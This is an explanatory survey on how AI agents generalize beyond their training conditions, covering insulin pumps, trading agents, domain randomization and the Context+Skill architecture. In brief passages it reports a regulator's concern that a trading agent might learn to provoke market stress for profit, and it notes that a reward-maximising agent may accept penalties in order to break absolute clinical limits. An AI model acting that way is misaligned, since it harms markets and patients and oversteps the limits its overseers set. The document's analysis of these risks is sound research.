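Automated insulin delivery systems, which adjust a pump using readings from a glucose sensor, already treat patients, with good average results. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* cites Swedish registry data on HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over roughly three months. HbA1c was 4.0 mmol/mol lower in adults who used these systems than in adults who wore a sensor but injected insulin themselves. But the analysis did not report separate results for people aged 65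 or over, and HbA1c is a poor guide to episodes of dangerously low glucose, which are a particular concern at that age.

Data from older users only partly solve the problem. *Insulin delivery characteristics and glycemic control in older adults*, which covers one commercial system, cautions that doctors may prescribe such devices selectively and that many older users depend on a younger spouse or carer. Good results in that group do not show that the system would be safe for someone of the same age who lives alone and has trouble reading the display.

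Regulators have concentrated on models that manufacturers change after approval. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the expected changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they bring. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works well for planned retraining on a new hospital's patients.

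A model can also become less accurate when its patients change, even if its software stays the same, so someone has to notice the decline. In September 2025 the FDA was still asking for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Zhao recommends that hospitals monitor results for different groups of patients and how often clinicians override the software. If these measures shift markedly, hospitals should review the system, return to an earlier version or test it again prospectively.

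### Changing markets and crowded trades

A trading agent also learns from the past, but the market regime, a persistent pattern in how prices behave, can change without any obvious sign in today's prices. For much of the two decades before 2021, American government bonds tended to rise when shares fell, so investors who held both had some protection. In 2022, inflation and rising interest rates pushed both down.

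Suppose an agent holds shares and bonds in amounts that would each, alone, give its portfolio a yearly volatility (standard deviation of returns) of 10%. If the correlation between the two is ρ, the volatility of the whole portfolio is 10% × √(2 + 2ρ). This is about 11% with a correlation of −0.4, which the agent might have learned from older data, but about 18% if the correlation changes to +0.6. The portfolio has become over 60% riskier without any trades, and the agent may need weeks or months of prices to estimate the new correlation reliably.

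Another danger is crowding, in which many firms hold similar positions, often because they trained similar models on the same data. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo examined a week in which several successful quantitative funds lost heavily. These funds bought shares their models rated as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive, largely with borrowed money. Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds sold their positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. The sales hurt every fund with similar holdings, and those funds then had to sell too.

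Borrowing makes the process much faster. Take a fund with $1 billion of its own money, $4 billion in shares it has bought and $4 billion in bets against other shares. If both sides move 2% the wrong way, it loses $160 million, or 16% of its own money. Its positions still total $8 billion, but at the original ratio of 8 to 1 its remaining $840 million supports only $6.72 billion. The fund has to close $1.28 billion of positions, eight times what it lost. Other funds hold the same shares, so these trades add to their losses and force more of them to cut back.

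Khandani and Lo did not have the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy of buying recent losers and selling recent winners. Without borrowed money, it lost almost 7% from 7 to 9 August, then gained nearly 6% on 10 August. Funds that sold on 9 August missed the recovery, which made their losses permanent. The S&P 500 index of large American companies had risen on both 7 and 8 August, so an agent watching the overall market would have had little warning. Their explanation remains a hypothesis, but the sharp recovery suggests that forced selling caused much of the fall.

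A more recent unwinding involved investors who had for years borrowed yen cheaply to buy assets with higher returns outside Japan. After the Bank of Japan raised interest rates on 31 July 2024, and weak American employment figures followed two days later, the yen rose and many investors rushed to close their positions. Japan's Nikkei 225 share index fell 12.4% on 5 August and rose 10.2% the next day. *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (2024), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes how the closing of leveraged positions amplified the turbulence. In both episodes, similar positions and borrowed money were enough to cause the turmoil without advanced AI.

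### When an agent's own trades move the price

A trading agent that places large orders also changes the market it learned from. By a common rule of thumb, an order moves the price by about σ√(Q/V), where σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the order's size and V is the day's trading volume. Suppose σ is 2% and the agent expects a share to rise by 0.5%. An order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.2%, which leaves room for a profit. An order for 25% of the volume moves it by about 1%, so the trade is likely to lose money.

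A backtest, a trial run on recorded prices, would give the agent the full 0.5% on both orders unless its designers corrected for this effect. Off-policy evaluation in medicine has a similar problem, since it also uses records from a time when nobody was following the new policy. Competitors may also notice the agent's pattern of orders and trade ahead of it, a reaction that recorded prices cannot reproduce.

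Automated trading can cause large losses within minutes. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, after a faulty software deployment caused old code on one server to send out millions of unintended orders. Because the cause was a deployment error, the case is not evidence about how well trading agents generalize.

Financial authorities have begun to examine how AI might behave in a crisis. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that firms using similar models could take similar positions and react to a shock in the same way, amplifying it. It also raised the possibility that an agent might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, found in *Monitoring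 Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that most authorities were at an early stage of tracking these risks and lacked good data.

These are concerns about what could happen. In a survey published in November 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that only 2% of the AI uses reported by British financial firms involved fully autonomous decisions. That figure covers every kind of use, from customer service to fraud detection, so it does not show what share of trading autonomous agents carry out.

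### How the dangers differ between sectors

The same weakness in an agent can have very different consequences on a road, in a hospital and in a market.

| | Driving | Health care | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does harm occur? | Usually within seconds | Minutes to hours after a wrong dose; sometimes much later | Minutes for a runaway program; days for crowded selling |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Not a serious injury | Sometimes, if staff notice early | Exchanges cancel some erroneous trades, but most losses stand |
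| Is there a safe default action? | Often stopping, though not in a flood or a live freeway lane | Handing over to a clinician, if one is available | Placing no new orders, though existing positions remain exposed |
| Does the environment react to the agent? | Yes, other road users respond | Yes, the patient's body responds and staff change their habits | Yes, prices move and competitors adapt |

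People can correct a system's mistake only if they have time to act before it causes harm. A doctor can question a recommended dose before giving it, which makes advisory software much safer than an insulin pump that acts while its user is asleep. The pump still allows more time to intervene than a car at 70 mph. However, human review helps only if people can tell good advice from bad, and staff who receive 30 alerts for every real case may start to ignore the alerts.

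Whether a harm can be reversed depends on the circumstances as well as the type of harm. Extra sugar can correct a small insulin overdose in a patient who is awake, but the same overdose may kill someone who lives alone and sleeps through it. A trading loss usually injures nobody directly. A firm with enough capital can absorb the loss, but one that has borrowed heavily may fail before the market recovers.

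Doing nothing can be dangerous in medicine and finance. A person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours if a pump stops delivering insulin. A fund that stops trading can still lose money on everything it owns. Selling everything is also risky because the fund may have to accept very bad prices, as some funds probably did in August 2007. The safe action depends on the context, so an agent that has misjudged the context may also choose the wrong fallback.

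Some limits can apply in every context. Zhao argues that absolute clinical prohibitions should not be encoded only as large penalties in an agent's reward, because an agent that maximises reward may accept the penalty in exchange for some other gain. Waymo's cars may have done something similar when they entered closed lanes to avoid other freeway hazards. A fixed maximum dose or a cap on the size of a trading position removes that choice, but it does not determine which action within the limit is right.

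A profitable trading pattern tends to weaken as traders put more money into it. An agent can therefore learn a market correctly and still end up outside its training distribution because it and similar agents acted on what they had learned. Roads and bodies do not change in this way. Ice has the same friction however many cars have learned to brake on it, and a patient's sensitivity to insulin does not fall because other patients use the same pump.

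## Why not simply put more variation into training?

If a car fails on ice because its simulator contained only dry road, engineers can add ice to the simulator. If an insulin agent was trained only on typical patients, they can add unusual ones. This approach doesn't require changing the agent, and experiments with robots and in driving simulators show that it can work very well. But some of its limits remain no matter how much data engineers collect.

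### How domain randomization works

In domain randomization, engineers choose a range for each of a simulator's settings, such as friction, the weight of an object or the colour of the lighting. Before every training run, the program draws a value from each range, and the agent practises in the resulting world. No simulator matches the real world exactly, but engineers hope that the real world will be like another of these simulated worlds.

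In symbols, λ is the list of settings, P is the distribution from which the program draws them, and J(π,λ) is the total reward that policy π earns in the world with settings λ. Training looks for the policy that maximises E[J(π,λ)], the average of this reward over draws of λ from P.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) shows how much varied training can help. OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate the cube, and a separate vision network estimated the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. The team trained this network only on simulated images. Without variation in those images, its orientation error was about 4° in simulation and 129° on real images, which is no better than picking an orientation at random. When the team varied the lighting, materials and camera positions, the error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

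### A robot hand that trained on ever wider ranges

Choosing the ranges of variation by hand is difficult. If they are too narrow, real-world conditions may fall outside them. If they are very wide from the start, the agent may fail so often that it has few successes to learn from.

Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of how widely to vary each setting, using a method they called automatic domain randomization. Training began in a single simulated world, with settings based on measurements of the real robot. At intervals, the program fixed one setting at the upper or lower end of its current range, drew the others at random and recorded how well the policy did. Once it had enough results for that end, it averaged them. It moved the end outwards by a small step if the average was above a high threshold, and inwards if the average was below a low one. The ranges therefore grew only as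 fast as the policy learned to cope with them. When the team trained new policies on fixed ranges instead, the widest ranges took the longest to learn.

The team first tested the method on a simpler task, in which the hand turned a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 in total. Each policy had ten trials on the real robot.

| How the team set the ranges | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the robot |
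|---|---|---|
| By hand, 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, 14 days of training | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two policies with equal training time did about equally well in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges did five times as well on the robot. By the end of its training, the third policy was practising on ranges about twice as wide, on average, as those the first could handle.

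The Rubik's cube was harder. A conventional program chose which faces to turn, and the policy controlled the fingers. Undoing a full scramble took 43 successful moves in a row. A policy trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 1.8 moves before it failed, while the best policy trained with automatic ranges averaged 26.8 and completed the full sequence in two trials out of ten. Those trials used a special cube that measured the angles of its own faces, and with cameras alone the policy never completed the sequence.

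This was a striking result for 2019, but it took about 13,000 years of simulated experience, accumulated over several months on a large computer cluster. The success rate is also very uncertain, because two successes in ten trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. And dropping the cube had no serious consequences, whereas a car or an insulin pump has to work correctly nearly every time.

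### What more variation does for driving

Driving policies face changes in many conditions at once. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained policies to drive from camera images and tested them in a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recordings of real drives. They described each environment by five factors: countryside or city, season, weather, day or night, and whether the car shared the road with other cars or with animals. They changed up to three of these factors between training and testing.

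A policy trained on dry summer days in the countryside scored 100% in those conditions, 63% with one factor changed, 56% with two and 49% with three. Across several policies, moving from countryside to city or from day to night reduced scores by about 31% on average, while changing from dry weather to rain reduced them by only 7%.

Policies did much better when they used image features from a large pretrained model. With features from BLIP-2, which was trained on a huge collection of images and text, scores stayed between 87% and 90% however many factors changed. That collection surely included city streets and night scenes, so this robustness probably also comes from variation in training, in this case BLIP-2's earlier training. However, each decision took about 2.4 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels about 47 m. A smaller pretrained model, DINO, needed about 40 milliseconds and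 averaged 84% across the changed conditions.

Adding environments to the training set helped too, but unevenly. After training only on summer days in the countryside, the BLIP-2 policy scored 60.6% on summer days in the city. When Mallak and Maalouf added summer nights in the countryside to its training, that score rose to 70.1%, but its score on country roads at night with animals fell from 86.2% to 80.8%. They ran 100 drives per condition, each lasting less than seven seconds, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

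Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 11.8 percentage points when the number of training recordings rose from 5 to 14, but the smaller set came from spring and the larger one from summer, so the season may explain part of the gain. When both sets came from summer, the gain was 4.8 points. A policy trained on one autumn recording did better overall than one trained on five spring recordings. For these policies, the choice of recordings mattered at least as much as their number.

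Practice on dark country roads can help an agent drive in a city by day, possibly because variation breaks accidental links between what the agent sees and what it should do. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small game in which an agent must reach the centre of a cross. Each of the four training contexts has a different starting arm and background colour. If the agent trains only on the best route in each context, it can learn to choose its direction by colour, which fails on a new background. If it also visits the other arms in each context, colour no longer predicts the right move.

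An earlier paper, *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023), reports an experiment in which agents were trained on 40 versions of a four-room maze. Agents that explored more during training did better in new versions, including some with room layouts they had never encountered. In the 2024 study, extra random moves improved results in new mazes slightly but made the agent's estimates of future reward less accurate. Results improved more when each training run started with a period of exploration, after which the agent practised the task from wherever it had ended up. In both studies the new mazes came from the same distribution as the training mazes, so the results do not show whether exploration helps in conditions beyond the trained range.

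Some conditions are so rare that engineers have to generate them. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D worlds. The Decoder reports Waymo's claim that most companies train their simulation models only on their own driving data, whereas Genie 3 had already learned from a large and varied collection of videos. The simulator also produces lidar data, the laser distance measurements that Waymo's cars use. It can simulate scenes that the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road or a flooded residential area. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company uses the simulator to train its driving software on unusual situations.

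About ten weeks after the announcement, an empty Waymo drove into the flood in San Antonio, although it had detected the water. Outsiders do not know which scenes the car had trained on, so the incident does not prove that generated floods are useless. But realistic images of floods mainly help a car recognise them. To learn the right response in simulation, the car also needs a simulator that correctly predicts what happens if it drives in. A model trained on videos may reproduce the look of floodwater without correctly representing how deep it must be to carry a car away.

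### Rare events outlast the data

Suppose 1,000 kinds of dangerous event can happen to a car, and each occurs on average once in 100 million miles (160 million km). If events happen independently, the chance that a particular kind does not occur in 100 million miles is e⁻¹, or about 37%. After recording that many miles, engineers would still have no example of about 368 kinds.

Each of those kinds is extremely rare, but together they occur 368 times in 100 million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a day would meet them three or four times a day.

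Twice as much data would still leave about 135 kinds unseen, and reducing the expected number to one would take about 690 million miles. In the real world, some events are also much rarer than others. Suppose there are another 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. After 690 million miles, about 933 of them would still be missing from the data, and the same fleet would meet one of those missing kinds roughly every 11 days. Even when a kind has been recorded, a single recording may not be enough to learn from.

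Engineers can simulate any event on this list as often as they like, provided that they think of it or their scene generator produces it. Simulating more miles does not reveal the events that both have left out.

Road testing cannot easily establish that the remaining events are harmless. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. If a car causes r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ʳⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the car must drive far enough without a death for this chance to fall to 5%:

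n = −ln(0.05) / r

The American death rate at the time was 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the test would require about 275 million miles without a death, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes from the report. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A death during the test would increase the distance required. Engineers would probably change the software many times in those years, and the miles driven with earlier versions might not count.

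Non-fatal crashes are more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates after far fewer miles, as Waymo's study did. But Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about either deaths or injuries before the cars went on sale.

### Combinations multiply

If each of k factors can take ten values, there are 10ᵏ combinations, so three factors give 1,000 and ten give 10 billion. At one simulated minute per combination, covering ten factors would take about 19,000 years of experience, more than OpenAI's robot hand had in all its training.

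Domain randomization trains the network on a sample of the possible combinations of factors and relies on it to generalize to the rest. This works well if each factor has much the same effect whatever the others are. But the harshest combinations are rare in the sample. If the program draws six factors evenly and independently, all six fall in the worst tenth of their ranges in only one run in a million. Engineers can sample harsh combinations more often, but only if they know which ones are harsh.

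The effect of several changes at once is hard to predict from the effects of single changes. In Mallak and Maalouf's tests, moving from countryside to city and from day to night each reduced scores by about 31%. Those losses would add up to 62%, but the two changes together reduced scores by only 29%, perhaps because city lights made the road easier to see. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced scores by 81%. These averages come from different groups of policies, so the comparison is only rough, but it gives little support to testing one factor at a time.

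### When contexts call for opposite actions

An agent can train on every context it will ever meet and still fail, if it cannot tell which one it is in. In Biedenkapp's example from earlier, the reward is the "exclusive or" of context and action, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the context is 1 with probability p, and a context-oblivious policy chooses action 1 with probability q. Its expected reward is

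p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If p is one half, this is one half for every q, which is no better than chance.

Unequal frequencies are more worrying for safety. If the context is 1 in only 10% of training runs, the best policy is to always choose action 1. This policy earns an average reward of 0.9, which looks good, but it fails every time in the rare context. More training with the same mix of contexts would reinforce this behaviour.

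In practice, contexts usually call for different amounts of the same action, and the agent has to compromise. Suppose every patient in a group has a glucose of 12 mmol/L that should come down to 6. One unit of insulin lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L in 90% of them and by 4 in the other 10%. The table compares three policies, with doses rounded to a tenth of a unit. The first maximises an average reward that falls with the square of glucose's distance from 6. The second gives the largest dose that keeps everyone above the lower limit of 3.9. The third doses each patient according to their insulin sensitivity.

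| Policy | Dose | Typical patient ends at | Sensitive patient ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on average | 2.5 units | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Safe for everyone | 2.0 units | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Knows the sensitivity | 3.0 or 1.5 units | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The policy with the best average gives one patient in ten a dangerous overdose. A heavier penalty for low glucose would bring its dose closer to 2.0 units, but then the typical patient's glucose would stay too high. Biedenkapp describes the same trade-off in reinforcement learning more generally, where agents trained by domain randomization learn behaviour that works on average, while agents trained against the worst case act very conservatively.

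If an agent cannot find out what kind of patient it is treating, the cautious dose is the right choice. But that dose is too low for nine patients in ten, just as braking early enough for ice is too early on a dry road. Training on a wider range of patients makes this worse. If the group also included patients twice as sensitive as the most sensitive ones now, the safe dose for everyone would be about 1 unit, and the typical patient would end at 10.

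### What networks do beyond their data

Automatic domain randomization widens the trained range, but some conditions may still lie beyond it. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies what networks predict outside that range. It looks mainly at networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common component that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

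Xu and colleagues proved that the predictions of such a network approach a straight line as the input moves away from the training data. If f is the network, v a direction from the origin and t the distance travelled in that direction, then for any further step h,

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βh as t → ∞

The slope β depends on the direction and the training data, and the difference from a straight line shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers two-layer networks, idealised as infinitely wide and learning in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various sizes, the predictions became almost perfectly straight as soon as the input left the range of the training data.

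Suppose a network has learned y = x² from values of x between −1 and 1. If it continues in a straight line beyond x = 1, where the curve's slope is 2, it predicts 5 at x = 3. The correct answer is 9, and the error keeps growing as x increases. Tests inside the training range would not reveal this problem, because the network may fit the curve almost perfectly there.

More varied data can solve the problem when the true relationship is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that, under similar assumptions, a network learns such a relationship everywhere if it has enough training data and the data extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, networks failed when one input never changed in training or when some inputs were always positive. Networks can also fail if two features always occur together, as in their example of a photograph collection in which camels appear only in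 deserts.

Xu and colleagues found that, for curved relationships, it helps to build the right curve into the network or its inputs. Stopping distance, for example, is proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the friction coefficient, so a network that receives 1/μ instead of μ only has to learn a straight line. But someone has to know the formula first, and the researchers acknowledge that this approach "requires domain knowledge or extensive model search".

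These results concern networks that predict numbers, not agents that act. A policy may still work outside its trained range if the right action stays the same or changes roughly in a straight line. The results also apply to context-aware policies, such as the earlier one that extended a straight line from dry road to ice.

### Why a few training contexts hide part of the task

Agents can have trouble with new contexts even when these are fully visible and come from the same distribution as the training contexts. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. Every zoo has a hand-drawn map that marks the otter enclosure. The robot can read the map or look through the enclosure windows, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo.

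In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on maps and ignore the windows. A new zoo's map also contains all the necessary information, but the robot may misread it because it has not seen enough maps to be sure how to read them. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, even though that was never the best choice in training.

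Ghosh and colleagues express this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot see part of the state. After training on data D, many environments M could still be the true one. Their probabilities, P(M|D), represent what the agent does not know. Acting in a new situation is then like acting in an environment that chance has drawn from P(M|D), without being told which one it is. A policy's expected reward in the new situation is its average reward over these possible environments:

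J(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

This problem is called the epistemic POMDP because the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. The best policy usually needs memory, since events during the task give clues about which environment the agent is in.

One experiment tested this with a game in which an agent must name the item of clothing in a picture. It keeps guessing until it is right and loses a point for each wrong guess. A standard agent that guessed wrong on a new picture repeated the wrong answer, because in training its first answer had always been right.

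Suppose that, given everything in the training data, a picture has a 60% chance of being a shirt, 30% of being a coat and 10% of being a dress, and that an agent must keep guessing until it is right. An agent that always guesses "shirt" never finishes in 40% of cases. An agent that remembers its guesses and moves on to the next most likely answer makes 0.5 mistakes on average. Without memory, the best strategy is to guess at random, choosing each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right, which leads to about 1.7 mistakes on average.

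The researchers also turned this idea into a practical method. They trained four policies on different but overlapping sets of game levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them into one. With 200 training levels per game, the combined policy beat a standard method on new levels in three of four video games and roughly matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in a maze game, the standard method did worse on new mazes after training than before.

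More training zoos would help the robot, and with enough of them it could learn to read any map. Until an agent has seen enough variation, however, it also needs a way to notice that its first choice was wrong and try something else. The theory assumes that the agent's starting beliefs give the true environment some chance of being real, so it offers no protection against a condition that those beliefs rule out.

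### Can variation and memory do the job together?

The policy controlling the Rubik's cube hand already had a form of memory, a recurrent network that carries information from one moment to the next. Akkaya and colleagues expected that if the training worlds varied enough, the policy could not memorise a solution for each and would have to learn to work out which kind of world it was in. It had no separate context module and did not receive the cube's size or weight as input. If it inferred these properties anyway, the case for building a separate context representation is weaker.

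There is good evidence that it did so. In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand took about 5.6 seconds for its first flip of the cube and about 4 seconds per flip once it had settled in. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, it slowed down and then recovered, although the cube and the hand had not changed. The same happened when they suddenly changed the physics of the simulation. When they disabled a random joint, failures rose sharply and then gradually became less common.

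The researchers also tested whether the policy's memory contained the context. They trained a small separate network to tell, from that memory alone, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were no better than chance at the start of a trial, but after a few seconds they were right more than 80% of the time. Predictions of the Rubik's cube's weight were right only 50% to 60% of the time. The weight may have mattered little because the policy turned the cube slowly and deliberately.

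On the real robot, the team put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several moves under each of these conditions, none of which appeared in training. The team did not measure how often it succeeded, so this is encouraging but weak evidence about conditions outside the trained range.

The main weakness for safety is that the policy could learn its context only by acting. The hand was most likely to fail in the first few flips, before the policy had gathered much information. It failed more often after the simulated physics changed than after the policy's memory was erased, probably because the policy kept acting on what it had learned about the old conditions.

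Memory also does not guarantee that an agent will learn to infer its context. In Mallak and Maalouf's driving tests, a policy given the last 16 camera images averaged 49% in changed conditions, while a similar policy given only the latest image averaged 57%. The 16-image policy scored only 61% in its own training conditions, so it may have trained badly. Sixteen images also cover only about half a second of driving, which may be too short to learn much about the road.

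The hand's success depended on its network's structure as well as its training data. A network without memory could have trained on the same ranges, but it could not have retained what it learned about the cube. It is still unclear which structure works best. OpenAI's trials on the real robot compared narrower and wider randomization but not different agent designs, so they do not show whether a separate context module would have achieved the same with less than 13,000 years of practice.

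## How does the Context+Skill system separate context from skill?

OpenAI's robot hand used a single network both to infer its context and to choose its movements. Context+Skill, which Tutum and his colleagues developed, divides this work among three networks. One has a memory, another responds only to the current observation, and the third uses the output of both to choose the action.

### An opponent model for poker

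The design comes from research on poker. Li's doctoral thesis, *Opponent Modeling and Exploitation in Poker Using Evolved Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), which Miikkulainen supervised, describes ASHE, a series of programs that play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Most strong poker programs approximate a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Such a program is hard to exploit, but it plays the same way against every opponent, so it wins less from weak players than it could.

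ASHE 1.0 had two memory networks that received the same information, such as the strength of the program's cards and the chips each player had bet. Li cleared one network's memory at the start of every hand and the other's only when the opponent changed, so the second network could accumulate evidence about how an opponent played. A decision network combined the two outputs into a score for how aggressively to play, and fixed rules turned the score into a bet.

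Li trained the program with a genetic algorithm against four simple opponents, each with a different weakness. The table compares its average winnings against them with those of Slumbot 2016, a strong equilibrium program. Winnings are measured in units of the big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand.

| Opponent's habit | ASHE 1.0, big blinds per hand | Slumbot, big blinds per hand |
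|---|---|---|
| Folds to almost any raise | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Never folds | 40.4 | 2.8 |
| Bluffs constantly | 36.2 | 5.0 |
| Bets exactly what its cards are worth | 9.8 | 4.5 |

The best ASHE 1.0 program adapted its play to each opponent. Against the timid player, it raised in 99% of hands before the first shared cards were dealt. It folded about five times as often against the honest bettor, whose raises meant strong cards, as against the bluffer.

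However, ASHE trained against all four of these opponents but not against Slumbot. ASHE 1.0 lost to Slumbot by 0.43 big blinds per hand, or 0.12 after Li added rules that limited its choice of bet sizes. The redesigned ASHE 2.0 kept statistics on what the opponent had done in each type of situation. Memory networks used these to estimate how likely the opponent was to fold and what ASHE's own cards were worth if nobody folded. ASHE 2.0 drew with Slumbot 2017, an improved version of Slumbot that beat ASHE 1.0 by 0.27 big blinds per hand.

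This result supports Tutum and Miikkulainen's claim that an opponent model helps against unfamiliar opponents, but the statistics that Li designed for ASHE 2.0 probably also contributed to the result.

Li's thesis also showed that an opponent model did not remove the need to train against different kinds of opponent. One copy of ASHE 2.0 was trained only against players who were too aggressive or too timid. Against opponents with other kinds of weakness, it did much worse than copies with more varied training.

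### Three small networks

Tutum and his colleagues replaced the opponent with the physics of a game. In Flappy Ball, their version of the mobile game Flappy Bird, a ball must fly through gaps between pipes. At each time step it can flap upward, flap forward, do both or glide. Gravity pulls it down, and only drag slows it. The agent receives six numbers: the ball's height, its horizontal and vertical speed, the distance to the nearest pipe, and the heights of that pipe's upper and lower parts. It does not receive the strength of gravity, drag or its own flaps, all of which can change between episodes.

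The Skill module is a feedforward network, which has no memory. It turns the six numbers into five, and the same observation always produces the same output. The Context module is a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with ten units. It has internal gates that control what it stores, what it discards and what it passes on. The Controller, another feedforward network, receives the five numbers from the Skill module and the ten from the Context module and chooses the action. If oₜ is the observation at time t, the system works as follows:

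uₜ = Skill(oₜ)

(hₜ, mₜ) = LSTM(oₜ, hₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁)

aₜ = Controller(uₜ, hₜ)

Here uₜ is the Skill module's output, hₜ is the Context module's output, mₜ is the content of its memory and aₜ is the action.

Suppose gravity normally adds 1.0 to the ball's downward speed in each time step but now adds only 0.58. The network can detect this change by comparing two successive observations, but not from a single one, because a ball at a given height and speed looks the same in both cases. The Context module can make such comparisons and keep the result for later time steps.

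The whole system has 1,207 adjustable weights, which is tiny by modern standards. Tutum and colleagues compared it with two ablations, versions that each lack one part. The skill-only network has a Skill module and a Controller (287 weights), and the memory-only network has a Context module and a Controller (982 weights).

The separation works in only one direction. The Skill module cannot store anything about gravity because it has no memory. But the Context module also receives the current observation, and nothing in the training prevents it from learning the skill as well. The memory-only network did learn to play Flappy Ball without a Skill module. Training also doesn't reward the Context module for estimating gravity correctly, so the module will represent gravity only if that helps get the ball through the pipes.

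### Evolving the weights

Tutum and colleagues trained their networks with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that can optimize for two goals at once. The usual reinforcement learning algorithms adjust a network's weights step by step in the direction that increases reward. NSGA-II instead starts with a population of networks with random weights (96 in Flappy Ball). In each generation, it combines the weights of successful networks, makes small random changes and tests the offspring. All three parts of a Context+Skill network evolve together.

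In Flappy Ball, the safety goal was to hit as few things as possible and the performance goal was to pass as many pipes as possible. NSGA-II ranks one network above another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. For example, a network that passes 20 pipes without a collision ranks above one that passes 18 with one collision, but not above one that passes 24 with three, so both of those can survive: the network with 20 passes and the one with 24. The researchers kept the performance goal because it preserves variety, which speeds up the search, but the network they finally selected had to be safe or very nearly so.

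Each network played 20 episodes per generation, in four groups of five called tasks. Each task varied one physical setting by up to 20% in either direction and kept the other three at their normal values. The program cleared the Context module's memory at the start of each task but kept it between episodes within a task. The program drew a new value of the varying setting for every episode, so what the module learned about gravity, for example, in one episode applied only roughly to the next.

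Evolution stopped when a network passed an average of at least 22 pipes per episode and averaged no more than 0.01 collisions. One collision in 20 episodes would give an average of 0.05, so the network had to complete all 20 without a collision.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags, and with CARLA, a driving simulator. Lunar Lander's two goals were total reward, which is high after a successful landing, and a short landing time. In CARLA, the performance goal was to finish as close as possible to the end of the track, and the safety goal was to keep this sum small:

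f₀ = Σₜ ( d(t) + 5.5 |θ(t) − θ(t−1)| )

In this formula, d is the car's distance from the centre of its lane and θ is its steering command, both recorded 30 times a second for up to 20 seconds. A car that stays in the middle of the lane and steers smoothly scores well. The sum does not include collisions, and the stopping rule accepted a network that finished 55 m short of its target. "Safety" therefore means something different in the three experiments, and only Flappy Ball's measure counts collisions directly.

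### Tests far outside the trained range

For the tests, the researchers fixed the networks' weights. To make the conditions harder, they widened the range of every setting and changed all the settings together instead of one at a time. In CARLA they also used a new track with sharper bends.

| | Flappy Ball | Lunar Lander | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings that varied | Upward flap, forward flap, gravity, drag | Main engine, side engines, mass | Response to steering, engine torque |
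| Range in training | ±20% | ±10% | ±15% |
| Range in testing | ±75% | ±50% | ±35% |
| Combinations tested | 10,000 | 8,000 | 1,225 |
| Share of the test space within the training limits | 0.5% | 0.8% | 18% |
| Times each network type evolved | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The shares in the table are calculated from the ranges. In Flappy Ball, each setting covered 40 percentage points in training and 150 in testing, so the training range is 0.4/1.5, or about 27%, of the test range. With four settings, the region within the training limits is (0.4/1.5)⁴, or about 0.5%, of the test space.

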